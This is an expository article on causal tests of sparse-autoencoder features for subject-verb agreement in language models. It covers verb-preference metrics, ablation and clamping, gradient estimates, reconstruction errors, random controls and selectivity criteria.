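They started by collecting verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. This excludes "uphold", because the model's vocabulary splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds". They also dropped forms like "houses" that are often nouns, keeping only verbs that an automatic parser had tagged as verbs in more than 75% of their occurrences. This left 367 pairs. With $P$ for probabilities before the intervention and $P'$ for those after it, the metric is

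$$B = N \sum_{v} \ln\!\left(\frac{P'(v_{\text{sing}})}{P'(v_{\text{plur}})}\right) p_v\, w_v \qquad\text{where}\qquad w_v = \frac{-1}{\ln\left(P(v_{\text{sing}}) + P(v_{\text{plur}})\right)}$$

The logarithm is the usual log ratio with the singular form in the numerator, so a plural feature that works as expected should lower $B$ when switched on. The weight $w_v$ reduces the influence of unlikely verbs, on which the model is unreliable. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives the wrong "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Their combined probability is 0.00012, so the pair's weight is −1/ln 0.00012 = 0.11. A pair with a combined probability of 0.15, which is 1,250 times as high, would have a weight of 0.53, which is less than five times as high.

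The other two factors are penalties. The factor $p_v$ is 1 if the intervention leaves the combined probability of the two verb forms unchanged, and smaller if that probability rises or falls. For example, an intervention that raises the combined probability of "shoot" and "shoots" scores lower on that verb. The factor $N$ penalizes changes in the combined probability of all non-verb tokens, so an intervention also scores lower if it changes how likely the model is to produce a verb.

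In the formula as printed, the penalties multiply the preference that remains after the intervention, not the change in preference. Suppose that $B$ is 2 for a singular sentence and −2 for its plural counterpart, and that an intervention leaves every ratio between singular and plural forms intact but disturbs the model enough for the penalties to halve $B$. $B$ then drops from 2 to 1, a quarter of the way to the plural value, although the model's choice between verb forms hasn't changed. Solinsky and Pakhomov express the effect of a swap as a fraction of the distance between the singular and plural values, so their smaller effects could partly reflect general disturbance. They also chose the penalties after exploring how various interventions affected the model, so the metric is partly fitted to the effects it measures. It is still a better guide to number agreement than "is/are" alone.

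### Probability and grammaticality

All of these measures use probability as evidence about grammar, but the two are different. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example from 1957, is grammatical but was highly improbable when he made it up. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for why comparing minimal pairs can still work.

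In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, and on whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. Let $s$ be a grammatical sentence with message $m$, and let $s'$ be a version of it with one error. If errors are rare, then approximately

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

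Here $\varepsilon$ is the small probability of making an error. The factor $A$ reflects how many different errors are possible and how likely similar messages are, and Hu and colleagues treat it as constant. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a margin of $-\log \varepsilon - \log A$. The message term cancels, leaving only the penalty for the error.

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $A$ = 0.5, the margin is 5.3. A common message might then have a grammatical sentence with a log-probability of −20 and an ungrammatical one at −25.3, while a rarer message has them at −30 and −35.3. The margin is the same in both pairs, but the ungrammatical sentence for the common message is more probable than the grammatical sentence for the rare one, so no single cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. On this account, that is true even for a model that knows the grammar perfectly.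 This weakens the case of critics who take the lack of a cut-off in real models as a sign that their probabilities don't capture grammaticality.

Tests on GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B modestly support this. The models preferred the grammatical member of a pair about 80% of the time. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with adjustments for length or word frequency. The two figures come from datasets that only partly overlap. Human ratings provide more direct support. In both English and Chinese, the difference in log-probability between the members of a pair tended to increase with the difference in how acceptable people found them.

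The argument fails when the two sentences suggest different messages, which can happen even if they differ by a single word. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Keeping the subject fixed and varying only the verb avoids this problem. "The moons emerge" and "The moons emerges" both contain the improbable subject, so its contribution cancels exactly. The next-token margin also avoids the problem because it compares two verbs after the same subject.

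Ablating a feature may also raise the message term, $\log P(m)$, by making a whole kind of content or style more likely. This raises the probability of both sentences in the pair, so the ungrammatical sentence can become more probable without any change in the model's preference for the grammatical one. The message term may not cancel as neatly as before, because the derivation assumes that the model estimates sentence probabilities reasonably accurately, and a model with some of its features removed may no longer do so.

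Hardy and Padó's results for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small show how large the shared part can be. When they ablated the 15 features with the highest sensitivity scores in one layer, the average log-probability rose by 0.263 for ungrammatical sentences, making them about 30% more probable, and by 0.229 for grammatical ones. The preference margin therefore fell by only 0.034, from an average of about 0.154 to 0.121, and the difference from ablating random features was not statistically significant. The rise for ungrammatical sentences would look like good evidence for error detectors if it were the only measurement, especially as ablating random features lowered their log-probability by 0.021.

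## Ablating, swapping and amplifying a feature

A causal test can remove a feature, give it the value it has in another sentence, or push it far above its usual level. All three interventions use the same arithmetic and differ only in the feature's new value. The interpretation of the result depends on that value and on the token and layer where the experimenter makes the change.

### The procedure

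Suppose the candidate is a plural feature that fires on "dogs" in "The dogs in the park". The experimenter then does the following:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the preference margin after "park".
2. Take the activation vector $x$ at "dogs" in the chosen layer and encode it into the feature activations $f$.
3. Decode $f$ into the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ and store the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$.
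4. Change the activation of one feature from $f_j$ to a new value $f'_j$, leaving the others alone.
5. Decode the altered list and add the stored error back.
6. Put the result in place of $x$, run the rest of the model and compute the margin again.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to a single addition. The decoder only multiplies and adds, so the unchanged features, the constant and the error together restore everything in $x$ except the edited feature's contribution. With $d_j$ for the feature's direction, the new vector is

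$$x' = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,d_j$$

In the earlier toy example, the vector at "dogs" was (3.0, 2.0, 0.1), and the "plural noun" feature had the direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 3.0. Removing the feature adds −3.0 × (1, 0, 0), which gives (0, 2.0, 0.1). The 0.1 that the autoencoder failed to rebuild remains. The formula can also be used to check the code, since setting a feature to its current value should leave the margin unchanged.

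Ablation subtracts only the feature's own contribution, so part of the vector may still point in the feature's direction. If the toy "profession" feature, with direction (0.6, 0, −0.8), had also been active at 2.0, it would have contributed 1.2 in the plural-noun direction, which would remain after the ablation. Such overlaps are unavoidable when a dictionary has many more directions than the vector has numbers. Solinsky and Pakhomov use dot products as feature values, which include these overlaps, so setting one to zero removes the whole component in that direction, provided the direction has length one. "Ablating a feature" can therefore mean slightly different things in different papers.

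### Choosing the new value

In an invented example, the plural feature has an activation of 3.0 on "dogs" and 0.2 on "dog", and its highest activation in a large corpus is 6.0. The table shows how much of the feature's direction each intervention adds.

| Intervention | New value | Added on "dogs" | Added on "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| Mean ablation | 1.6 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
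| Swap | the other noun's value | −2.8 | +2.8 |
| Clamping to twice the maximum | 12.0 | +9.0 | +11.8 |

Zero ablation on "dogs" tests whether the feature is necessary for the model to assign "are" a higher probability than "is" in this sentence. On "dog", the feature is nearly inactive, so ablating it changes almost nothing and cannot show whether the feature would be sufficient to produce a plural verb.

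Mean ablation also tests necessity, but it sets the feature to its average value over the test sentences. Marks and colleagues compute this average separately for each position in the sentence. Mean ablation preserves what the sentences have in common. For instance, a feature that fires equally on every noun in second position keeps its usual value, whereas zero ablation would switch it off and might disturb how the model handles nouns in general. However, a plural feature's average lies between its values on singular and plural nouns, and the model may rarely produce such a value on a real noun.

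A swap can test whether a feature is necessary, by giving "dogs" the singular value, and whether it is sufficient given the rest of the sentence, by giving "dog" the plural value. Both values occur in real sentences, which is a big advantage. The combination may still be unusual, since the edited vector for "dog" has one plural feature in an otherwise singular noun. Marks and colleagues use swaps when they have pairs of sentences and zero ablation when they have only single sentences.

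Clamping holds a feature at a fixed value, often a multiple of its maximum observed activation. If the model then prefers "are", the feature's direction can promote plural verbs at that strength. This shows only a weak form of sufficiency, because the feature may never reach that value without clamping.

Even a successful ablation shows only that the model needs the feature for the output being tested. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French intact. Similarly, a model that switches from "are" to "is" after an ablation may still represent the dogs as plural for other purposes, such as choosing "they" later.

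### Choosing the token and the layer

A change at "dogs" can affect the verb only if a later attention sublayer carries it to "park". The same edit made after the last attention sublayer would have no effect on the verb, even if the feature was essential a few layers earlier.

An edit can also come too late, after the information has moved to another token. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an Alignment Forum study of agreement in Gemma-2-2B, looks at sentence beginnings like "The girl that the assistants hate". In the circuit it examines, attention brings the subject's number to the last token at layer 16. If that is the only route, ablating a number feature on "girl" at layer 20 leaves the copy on "hate" untouched. An edit to "hate" at layer 10 is too early, because the subject's number has not arrived.

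Some features fire on several tokens. Marks and colleagues found features in Gemma-2-2B that fire on every token of a plural noun phrase except those in singular phrases inside it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M copies a plural-verb feature onto all the tokens of a relative clause after a plural subject. Editing a feature on only one of these tokens may have little effect because the others still carry the information.

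The effect of removing a feature also depends on which vector the autoencoder reads. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders for Pythia-70M's layers read what each sublayer adds to a token's running total, rather than the total itself. Removing a plural feature from one sublayer's output therefore leaves in place any information about grammatical number that the embedding or earlier sublayers have already added. A small effect is easier to interpret if the experimenter has also tested the feature's counterparts in earlier layers.

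### Singularization and pluralization strength

A change of 0.5 in a preference is large if the singular and plural sentences differ by 1 and small if they differ by 6. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore express the effect of a swap as a fraction of that difference. Their measure uses $B$, the preference for singular verbs over many verb pairs. For a singular sentence $s$ and its plural partner $p$, the two strengths are

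$$\text{singularization} = \frac{B(p \mid \text{do}(f = f_s)) - B(p)}{B(s) - B(p)}$$

$$\text{pluralization} = \frac{B(s \mid \text{do}(f = f_p)) - B(s)}{B(p) - B(s)}$$

where $f_s$ and $f_p$ are the feature's values in the two sentences. A strength of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the preference all the way to the partner's value. A negative strength means that the preference moved the wrong way.

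Suppose $B$ is 2.4 for "The dog in the park" and −1.6 for "The dogs in the park", a difference of 4.0. Setting the feature on "dogs" to its value on "dog" raises $B$ from −1.6 to 0.8, so the singularization strength is 2.4/4.0 = 0.60. Setting the feature on "dog" to its value on "dogs" lowers $B$ from 2.4 to 2.0, so the pluralization strength is −0.4/−4.0 = 0.10.

This feature is closer to being necessary than to being sufficient. This could be because several plural features must be active together before the model predicts a plural verb, so removing one has a large effect and adding one has little. If any one of several features were enough, the pattern would be reversed. Because features can combine in these ways, their strengths need not add up to 1.

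Solinsky and Pakhomov average the strengths over all the sentence pairs in a set and treat a feature as important if either average exceeds 0.2. To measure the effect of one feature on another, they use the same formulas but replace $B$ with the later feature's activation.

Averages of ratios can be misleading when some denominators are small. If an attractor leaves $B$ at 0.1 for the singular sentence and −0.1 for the plural one, a change of only 0.3 gives a strength of 1.5. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* had this problem with a similar ratio, the share of the model's preference that remains when only part of the network works normally. The average for one circuit was 0.83 over all sentences but fell to 0.53 when the researchers kept only sentences with a margin above 4, where the correct verb is at least 55 times as probable as the wrong one. Solinsky and Pakhomov's strengths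 may be less affected, but their sentences with attractors are most at risk.

### Cheap estimates of the effect

Testing 32,768 features at each of five tokens would take 163,840 extra model runs per sentence. Many researchers therefore estimate the effects first and run the full intervention only on the most promising features.

The simplest estimate is attribution patching. It takes the slope of the margin $m$ with respect to the feature's activation, and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the new value:

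$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}\,(f'_j - f_j)$$

The slope is the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient of $m$ at the activation vector, so one backward pass gives the slopes for all features. Marks and colleagues explain that two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every swap in a sentence pair.

A language model isn't linear, so the slope changes between the two values. Integrated gradients, which takes more compute, averages the slope over several points between them. Marks and colleagues use ten points.

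As an artificial example of the difference, suppose the margin is $m = 0.2f^2$, where $f$ is a feature's activation, so the slope is $0.4f$. The table compares the true effect of switching the feature on (from 0 to 3) and off (from 3 to 0) with the two estimates.

| Change | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, 0 to 3 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Off, 3 to 0 | −1.80 | −3.60 | −1.62 |

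Attribution patching gives an estimate of zero for the effect of switching the feature on, because the slope is zero at the starting point, and it gives twice the true effect of switching the feature off. Integrated gradients comes within 10% of the true effect in both cases.

The simple method does better than this on real features. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 sentence pairs with relative clauses and found attribution patching generally accurate. The main exceptions were in the earliest layers, where it underestimated the effects. Integrated gradients improved those estimates considerably.

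Unfortunately, the earliest layers are also where a model first marks a noun as plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov used gradients to pick out the 60 candidate features with the strongest estimated effects in Pythia-70M. For subjects followed by a prepositional phrase, as in "The man in the park", this filter found three plural features in the first layer. For sentences with an embedded clause, which began like "The man that the dog", it found only one of the three. But when the researchers inserted the other two on the embedded noun ("dog"), both strongly promoted plural verbs.

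The filter did worse on the embedding layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers had to test every feature in full. The grammatical number features it had missed there were again mainly in the embedded-clause set. The same exhaustive search in Pythia-70M's embedding layer found nothing new. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that gradients shrink before reaching the early layers of the bigger models.

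The final version of their filter was cruder than attribution patching because it ranked features by slope alone, ignoring how much each feature's value differed between the singular and plural sentences. A feature with a modest slope but a large difference could easily miss the cut-off, which was the top 100 features at each token. Integrated gradients might have recovered some of the missed features, given how much it helped Marks and colleagues in early layers. Only the full intervention can settle whether the model uses a feature, and a low gradient score is not evidence that it doesn't.

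### Dropping the reconstruction error

Some experimenters skip the step that adds the error back and run the model on the altered reconstruction. The new vector is then

$$x' = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,d_j - \varepsilon$$

so the margin reflects two changes at once. If it falls, the feature may have been responsible, or the missing error, or both.

The error is small, but removing it has a surprisingly large effect. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced an activation vector with either the autoencoder's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. An experimenter who drops the error should at least compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, so that both runs lack the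 error.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* provides the most detailed evidence on agreement. The paper used the relative-clause sentences in which Gemma-2-2B strongly preferred the correct verb, 16,433 out of 50,538. It replaced the errors at the last token with their average values in every layer except the last two. On a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with all its features and errors set to their averages, performance fell to 0.13. The model lost nearly all of its preference for the correct verb, even though the experiment did not directly change any features.

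They then kept the errors averaged out but set some later features back to their normal values. Restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 brought performance back to roughly 0.8. This suggests that the model needs the errors in earlier layers to compute these features, and that much of the errors' effect on the verb passes through these features. Restoring only a "plural subject" feature at layer 18 was not enough, although the researchers had hoped that this single feature would account for the effect.

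One possible explanation is that the errors contain number features that the autoencoders never learned. Another is that they contain half-finished features, which the model builds up over several layers and which an autoencoder trained on one layer can't recognise. A third is that they carry no information about number and only keep the vector within the range that later layers can handle. But the study also found that giving the errors their values from the partner sentence moved the model towards the partner's verb. This is hard to reconcile with the third explanation, because errors that only kept the vector in range would not have that effect.

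The researchers call their results preliminary, and some are odd. Setting the errors to zero should disturb the model more than setting them to their average, but restoring late features worked better after zeroing. Restoring 100 features in layers 16 to 19 returned performance to 1.0.

Marks and colleagues had already found that removing the reconstruction errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing them only from the outputs of individual sublayers did less harm.

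Keeping the error avoids this disruption, but the error may contain part of the number information. Ablating a plural feature would then leave that part in place, and the verb might not change even though the model normally uses the feature. An experimenter can check for this by swapping the error between the two sentences as if it were another feature. If that swap changes the margin a lot, a null result for the features is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use them.

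### Beyond the normal range

Researchers often have to amplify a feature well beyond its natural maximum before the model's output changes visibly. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, amplified features for number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They recorded each feature's maximum activation over 20 million tokens, then clamped the feature to a multiple of that maximum while the model translated a sentence, keeping the reconstruction error. A single feature was often enough to change, say, the tense of the translation.

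But the researchers had to tune the multiples for each concept and language, and usually had to set the feature outside its observed range. At extreme values, the models could produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. The researchers edited only the last token at each step because this made such failures less likely.

The obvious objection is that a large enough push may produce an effect that the feature never has in normal use. Imagine a feature in the last layer whose direction favours "are" over "is" very slightly, by 0.05 per unit of activation. At a normal activation of 3 it adds 0.15 to the margin and makes "are" about 1.16 times as probable relative to "is". Clamped to 60, it adds 3.0 and makes "are" 20 times as probable. The clamped feature looks like a powerful plural feature, though its ordinary contribution is negligible. (The calculation ignores the rescaling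 that the model applies to the vector before producing its output. Rescaling weakens the push somewhat but also shrinks everything else in the vector, including whatever the sentence itself contributed.)

This objection limits what amplification can prove, but the method is still useful. It can show which way a direction shifts the model's output, and an experimenter can start from normal values and raise the strength gradually. An effect that appears within the feature's natural range is much better evidence than one that appears only at several times its maximum. Researchers also need to know how much effect a random direction of the same size would have.

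Researchers also disagree about whether sparse features are useful for steering, which means controlling the text that a model writes. In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced a benchmark called AxBench and concluded that even simple baselines steer better than sparse autoencoders, and that plain prompting steers best by a wide margin. Arad and colleagues replied the same year that the problem was the choice of features, and that features which promote the right words steer well.

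Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also defend the autoencoders and blame the choice of features and their labels. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on labels written by a language model. They then clamped each feature to values between 100 and 575 and chose the best value for each one, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features. On AxBench, the results came close to those of LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better.

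They selected features by combining a match score with a test of whether the feature promotes its own associated words. When they dropped the test and used the match score alone, steering got only slightly worse. This bears directly on grammatical features, because it suggests that a carefully scored match can be a decent guide to what amplifying a feature does, at least for topics.

I would not assume this result carries over to agreement. The labels were topics like baseball, and a topic feature can succeed by making a few related words more likely anywhere in the text, whereas a subject-number feature has to change the form of one specific verb. AxBench also differs from a minimal-pair test in what it measures. A language model rates each text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if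 any rating is zero. A feature that reliably turns "is" into "are" but makes the rest of the text incoherent would fail on AxBench.

Steering is therefore weak evidence of whether a model uses a feature, both when it works poorly and when it works well at an activation of 500. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. For agreement, a swap within the feature's normal range is more relevant evidence than either result.

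## Controls and criteria for passing the test

Suppose that ablating a candidate plural feature on "dogs" lowers the preference margin after "The dogs in the park" from 1.39 to 0.90. This is what one would expect if the model uses the feature for agreement. But "is" is more common than "are", so an edit that merely disturbs the model may push it back towards "is", and with a plural subject that looks the same as a loss of plural information. The shift is good evidence of use only if some further conditions hold:

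- The margin moves in the direction that the grammatical category predicts.
- It moves further than it does under comparable random edits.
- The edit has little effect where the category should make no difference. For a feature that supposedly detects errors, this means grammatical sentences.
- The edit affects the tested contrast more than it affects anything else.
- In ordinary, unedited sentences, the feature's value follows the category.

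### A direction fixed in advance

The experimenter has to use the grammar to predict the direction of the shift before running the test. Accepting a large shift in either direction and explaining it afterwards gives every feature two chances to pass by luck. For a plural-subject feature, an especially useful edit is to set the feature to its plural value on "dog". This should make "are" more likely, which a general drift towards "is" can't explain.

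A feature's activation pattern is a poor guide to whether ablating the feature will raise or lower the probability of the right answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tried to predict this direction for single features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, on tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Among ablations that had any effect, a regression of the answer's log-probability on the feature's activation predicted the direction correctly in only 17 to 35% of cases, while a prediction from the model's gradients was correct in 91 to 97%. The regression did worse than chance, presumably in part because it used the feature's activation only at the last token, and so predicted no change for features that fire only on earlier tokens. A subject-number feature that fires on "dogs" is often one of these.

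### Controls that resemble the candidate

The simplest random control repeats the intervention on features chosen at random, but most of these will be inactive. In a dictionary of 32,768 features with 32 active on each token, a random feature has on average a 1 in 1,024 chance of being active on a given token. About 98.5% of the time, ablating 15 random features on that token would change nothing. Any candidate feature that is active and has some effect would beat this control, even if it is unrelated to grammar.

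Hoang and colleagues compared candidate features with matched controls. They tested Gemma-2-2B on tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, using only examples that the model got right. For each set of candidates, they drew 20 control sets of the same size, with similar firing frequency and average strength. Ablating the control sets lowered accuracy from 100% to between 92.1% and 98.7% on average, depending on the task and the autoencoder. Ablating the candidates always lowered accuracy more, but sometimes only slightly. In one case, ablating five candidates lowered accuracy to 95.7% and ablating the matched controls lowered it to 98.3%, so ablating similar features would have caused about 40% of the drop.

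Another approach matches the size of the edit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set one by one until together they would remove a vector about as long as the one the candidates remove. This length depends on the angles between the features' directions as well as on their activations, so matching the sum of the activations isn't enough. Two features that each have an activation of 3 remove a vector of length 6 if their directions coincide, but only about 4.2 if they are at right angles.

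Edits of the same size can have very different effects. In the Turkish example of Guo and colleagues, ablating the feature with the best association score hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating a lower-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. Matching edits by size therefore requires a further check on whether strength explains the result. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired each feature tied to a single token in Gemma-2-2B with five random features of similar strength, ablated at the same positions, and then divided the features into quarters by strength. Even in the weakest quarter, ablating the single-token features did more damage than ablating their controls, though the difference was smaller than in the strongest quarter.

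The number of controls matters too. A single random control, however well matched, cannot show how much random effects vary. With 20 random edits, a candidate that is no different from them still has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of having the largest effect. With 50, the chance is 2%.

### Random directions

An experimenter can also push the activation vector in a random direction that belongs to no feature. This is a natural control for amplification, because the edit may be large enough to damage the model whatever its direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) arranges such tests in a grid. The rows are a single feature, several features together and a random direction, and the columns are different edit strengths.

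Researchers studied the philosophical tone that small chat models adopt when asked what fascinates them. When they suppressed three features associated with this tone together in Qwen3-1.7B, the model wrote recipes with the right layout but with meaningless codes in place of ingredients and quantities. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 texts. The researchers repeated the test with 50 random directions, at a strength that distorted the activation vectors about as much, making them 50 to 58% longer and turning them by about 50 degrees. Only 6 of these 2,400 texts contained the codes.

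The random directions still did damage, reducing the variety of the model's vocabulary to 0.65 of its normal level. Five other trios of features, matched for the size of the edit, also damaged the text in various ways but never produced the codes. A random control may therefore damage the model, but it must show what general damage looks like so that the experimenter can tell whether the candidate does something else. In an agreement test, this means comparing the candidate's shift in the margin with the whole spread of shifts from random directions of the same length.

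The test should also include both negative and positive steering strengths. One feature fired mostly when the model disclaimed having thoughts or feelings. Without intervention, the model did this in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly suppressing the feature reduced the rate of disclaimers to 3.1%, as its label predicts, but amplifying it equally strongly reduced the rate to zero. A researcher who only suppressed the feature would have concluded that it promotes disclaimers, the opposite of what amplification alone would suggest.

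### A test that random vectors passed

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a case in Pythia-70M where the control completely changed the conclusion. They had found that a plural-noun feature on the subject raises a plural-verb feature on the last token, and that one attention head carries 56% of this effect. An attention head determines how much to copy from each earlier token by comparing a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from the earlier one. The researchers wanted to find the feature in the query vector that makes the head attend to a subject.

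They trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the head's query and key vectors, then ablated these features from the query one at a time. Ablating 113 of them (11.04%) weakened the link between the plural noun and the plural verb by more than half. When they ablated 1,024 random vectors as a control, 119 (11.62%) had the same effect, so the first result alone doesn't show that the autoencoder found a rich set of features for finding subjects.

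The link is evidently easy to break, so breaking it is not evidence about any particular feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that this autoencoder was useless for studying the attention link. They suspect that query and key vectors hold too little information for such a large dictionary. The result doesn't show that the head ignores the subject's grammatical role.

This test used random vectors in place of an untrained autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. The frozen versions were modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions. When classifiers used the five best features for a concept, the gap was 3 to 8%. Good scores on such measures are therefore weak evidence that the model uses the learned directions. A causal test would be more convincing if the same procedure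 failed on a partly random autoencoder.

### Selectivity

If the model needs a number feature for agreement, ablating it on "dogs" should make the grammatical "The dogs are" less probable, so the test can't require that grammatical sentences be unaffected. The ablation should not change the choice of verb after singular subjects, the total probability of verbs, or predictions unrelated to number. Solinsky and Pakhomov control for the second of these by penalizing changes in the total probability of verbs.

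*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) turns selectivity into a test statistic. It compares how much an ablation harms predictions at positions associated with a concept and at all other positions:

$$S = \frac{D}{\text{SE}(D)} \qquad\text{where}\qquad D = \Delta L_{\text{concept}} - \Delta L_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the rise in the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability of the token that comes next, and $\text{SE}(D)$ is the standard error of the difference $D$. A feature passes if $S$ exceeds 1.96 and the loss at the concept's positions rises. The concepts were specific next tokens, each paired with a feature that fired unusually often before it. In two Pythia models, 45% of the features with the strongest associations passed, compared with only about 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

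The low pass rate among controls shows that the test rarely passes a feature just for being active. But $S$ measures how certain the difference is, so the size of the effect has to be judged separately. A difference of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.004 gives $S = 2.5$ and passes, and with enough text almost any real difference will pass.

A selective effect can still be small. In *indirect object identification*, a standard test for GPT-2, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated features that each fired for a particular name. When that name was the answer, ablation lowered its margin by 0.67 on average, which roughly halves its odds against the other name. Ablation had almost no effect when another name was the answer. Even with fifteen such features ablated together, the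 model still got 98% of the prompts right, so it does not depend on these features, though they contribute to the answer.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measures selectivity without choosing a target behaviour. Duan adds a small amount of a feature's direction in many contexts, then checks how consistently the model's output scores move in the same direction and how many features in a later layer change. The second measure suits grammatical features better, because a feature that always promotes the plural form could still appear to change the output inconsistently. For example, it might favour "are" over "is" in one sentence and "run" over "runs" in another.

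### Hardy and Padó's three criteria

Hardy and Padó's search for features that detect grammatical errors is the most systematic attempt to combine such conditions. They tested six models from three families on 13 BLiMP phenomena, with autoencoders at four depths in each model (25, 50, 65 and 85% of the layers). For each phenomenon and layer, they selected the features with the highest sensitivity scores. They then ran every sentence pair three times with the autoencoder in place: once unedited, once with the selected features set to zero, and once with an equal number of random features set to zero. Because all three runs included the autoencoder, its reconstruction error alone could not produce a difference between them.

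If the candidates detect errors and lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences, ablating them should raise that probability. Hardy and Padó require three results:

- **F1:** The log-probability of ungrammatical sentences rises, and rises more than under the random control.
- **F2:** The log-probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and does not differ significantly from the random control.
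- **F3:** The ablation affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, and the difference exceeds that under the random control.

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena passed with statistical significance in at least one layer, and gives the total number of passes in brackets. To pass a combination of criteria, a phenomenon had to meet all of them in the same layer.

| Criteria | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
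|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 9 (11) | 13 (13) | 13 (13) | 8 (8) | 10 (10) | 6 (6) |
| F2 | 6 (6) | 0 (4) | 1 (2) | 4 (4) | 0 (1) | 1 (2) |
| F3 | 5 (10) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 4 (8) | 3 (9) |
| F1 and F2 | 2 (4) | 0 (3) | 1 (1) | 3 (4) | 0 (1) | 1 (2) |
| All three | 1 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |

Many phenomena pass on F1, but only one, in GPT-2, passes all three criteria with significance. Someone who tested only F1 would have reported error detectors in all six models and for every phenomenon in the two smaller Gemma models.

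F1 may also be too easy to pass. The random features all had a nonzero sensitivity score, so they fired on some of the sentences, but Hardy and Padó did not match them to the candidates in how often or how strongly they fired. The candidates' larger effect may therefore come partly from being more active. Most of the phenomena that pass F1 fail F2, and F2 was still mostly unmet when the researchers ablated only the highest-scoring feature.

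### Recomputing the third criterion

F3 is described as a test of whether the ablation has a stronger effect on ungrammatical sentences, but its formula tests whether the ablated model prefers them on average. The formula takes the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentence minus that of the grammatical one in the ablated model, and the average must be positive. How much the ablation changed the model's preference doesn't matter.

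We can instead compute the change from Hardy and Padó's results for GPT-2. The fall in the preference margin is the rise for ungrammatical sentences minus the rise for grammatical ones. The table gives this fall for the candidates and for the random control. The last column gives the margin left after ablating the candidates, which must be negative to meet F3 as printed.

| Phenomenon | Change, ungrammatical | Change, grammatical | Fall in margin | Fall in margin, random control | Margin after ablation |
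|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.263 | 0.229 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.121 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 0.185 | 0.046 | 0.140 | 0.007 | 0.521 |
| Anaphor agreement | −0.170 | −0.211 | 0.041 | 0.000 | 3.775 |
| Filler-gap dependency | 0.594 | 0.204 | 0.391 | 0.010 | −0.307 |
| Island effects | −0.796 | −0.735 | −0.062 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
| Negative polarity items | 0.247 | 0.170 | 0.076 | 0.001 | −3.896 |
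| Argument structure | −0.019 | −0.025 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.128 |
| Selectional restrictions | 0.426 | 0.216 | 0.210 | −0.005 | −0.977 |
| Control and raising | 0.022 | −0.088 | 0.110 | 0.006 | −3.176 |
| Binding | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 1.036 |
| Ellipsis | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 3.355 |
| Quantifiers | 0.439 | 0.129 | 0.310 | −0.002 | −0.530 |
| Irregular forms | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.004 | −0.755 |

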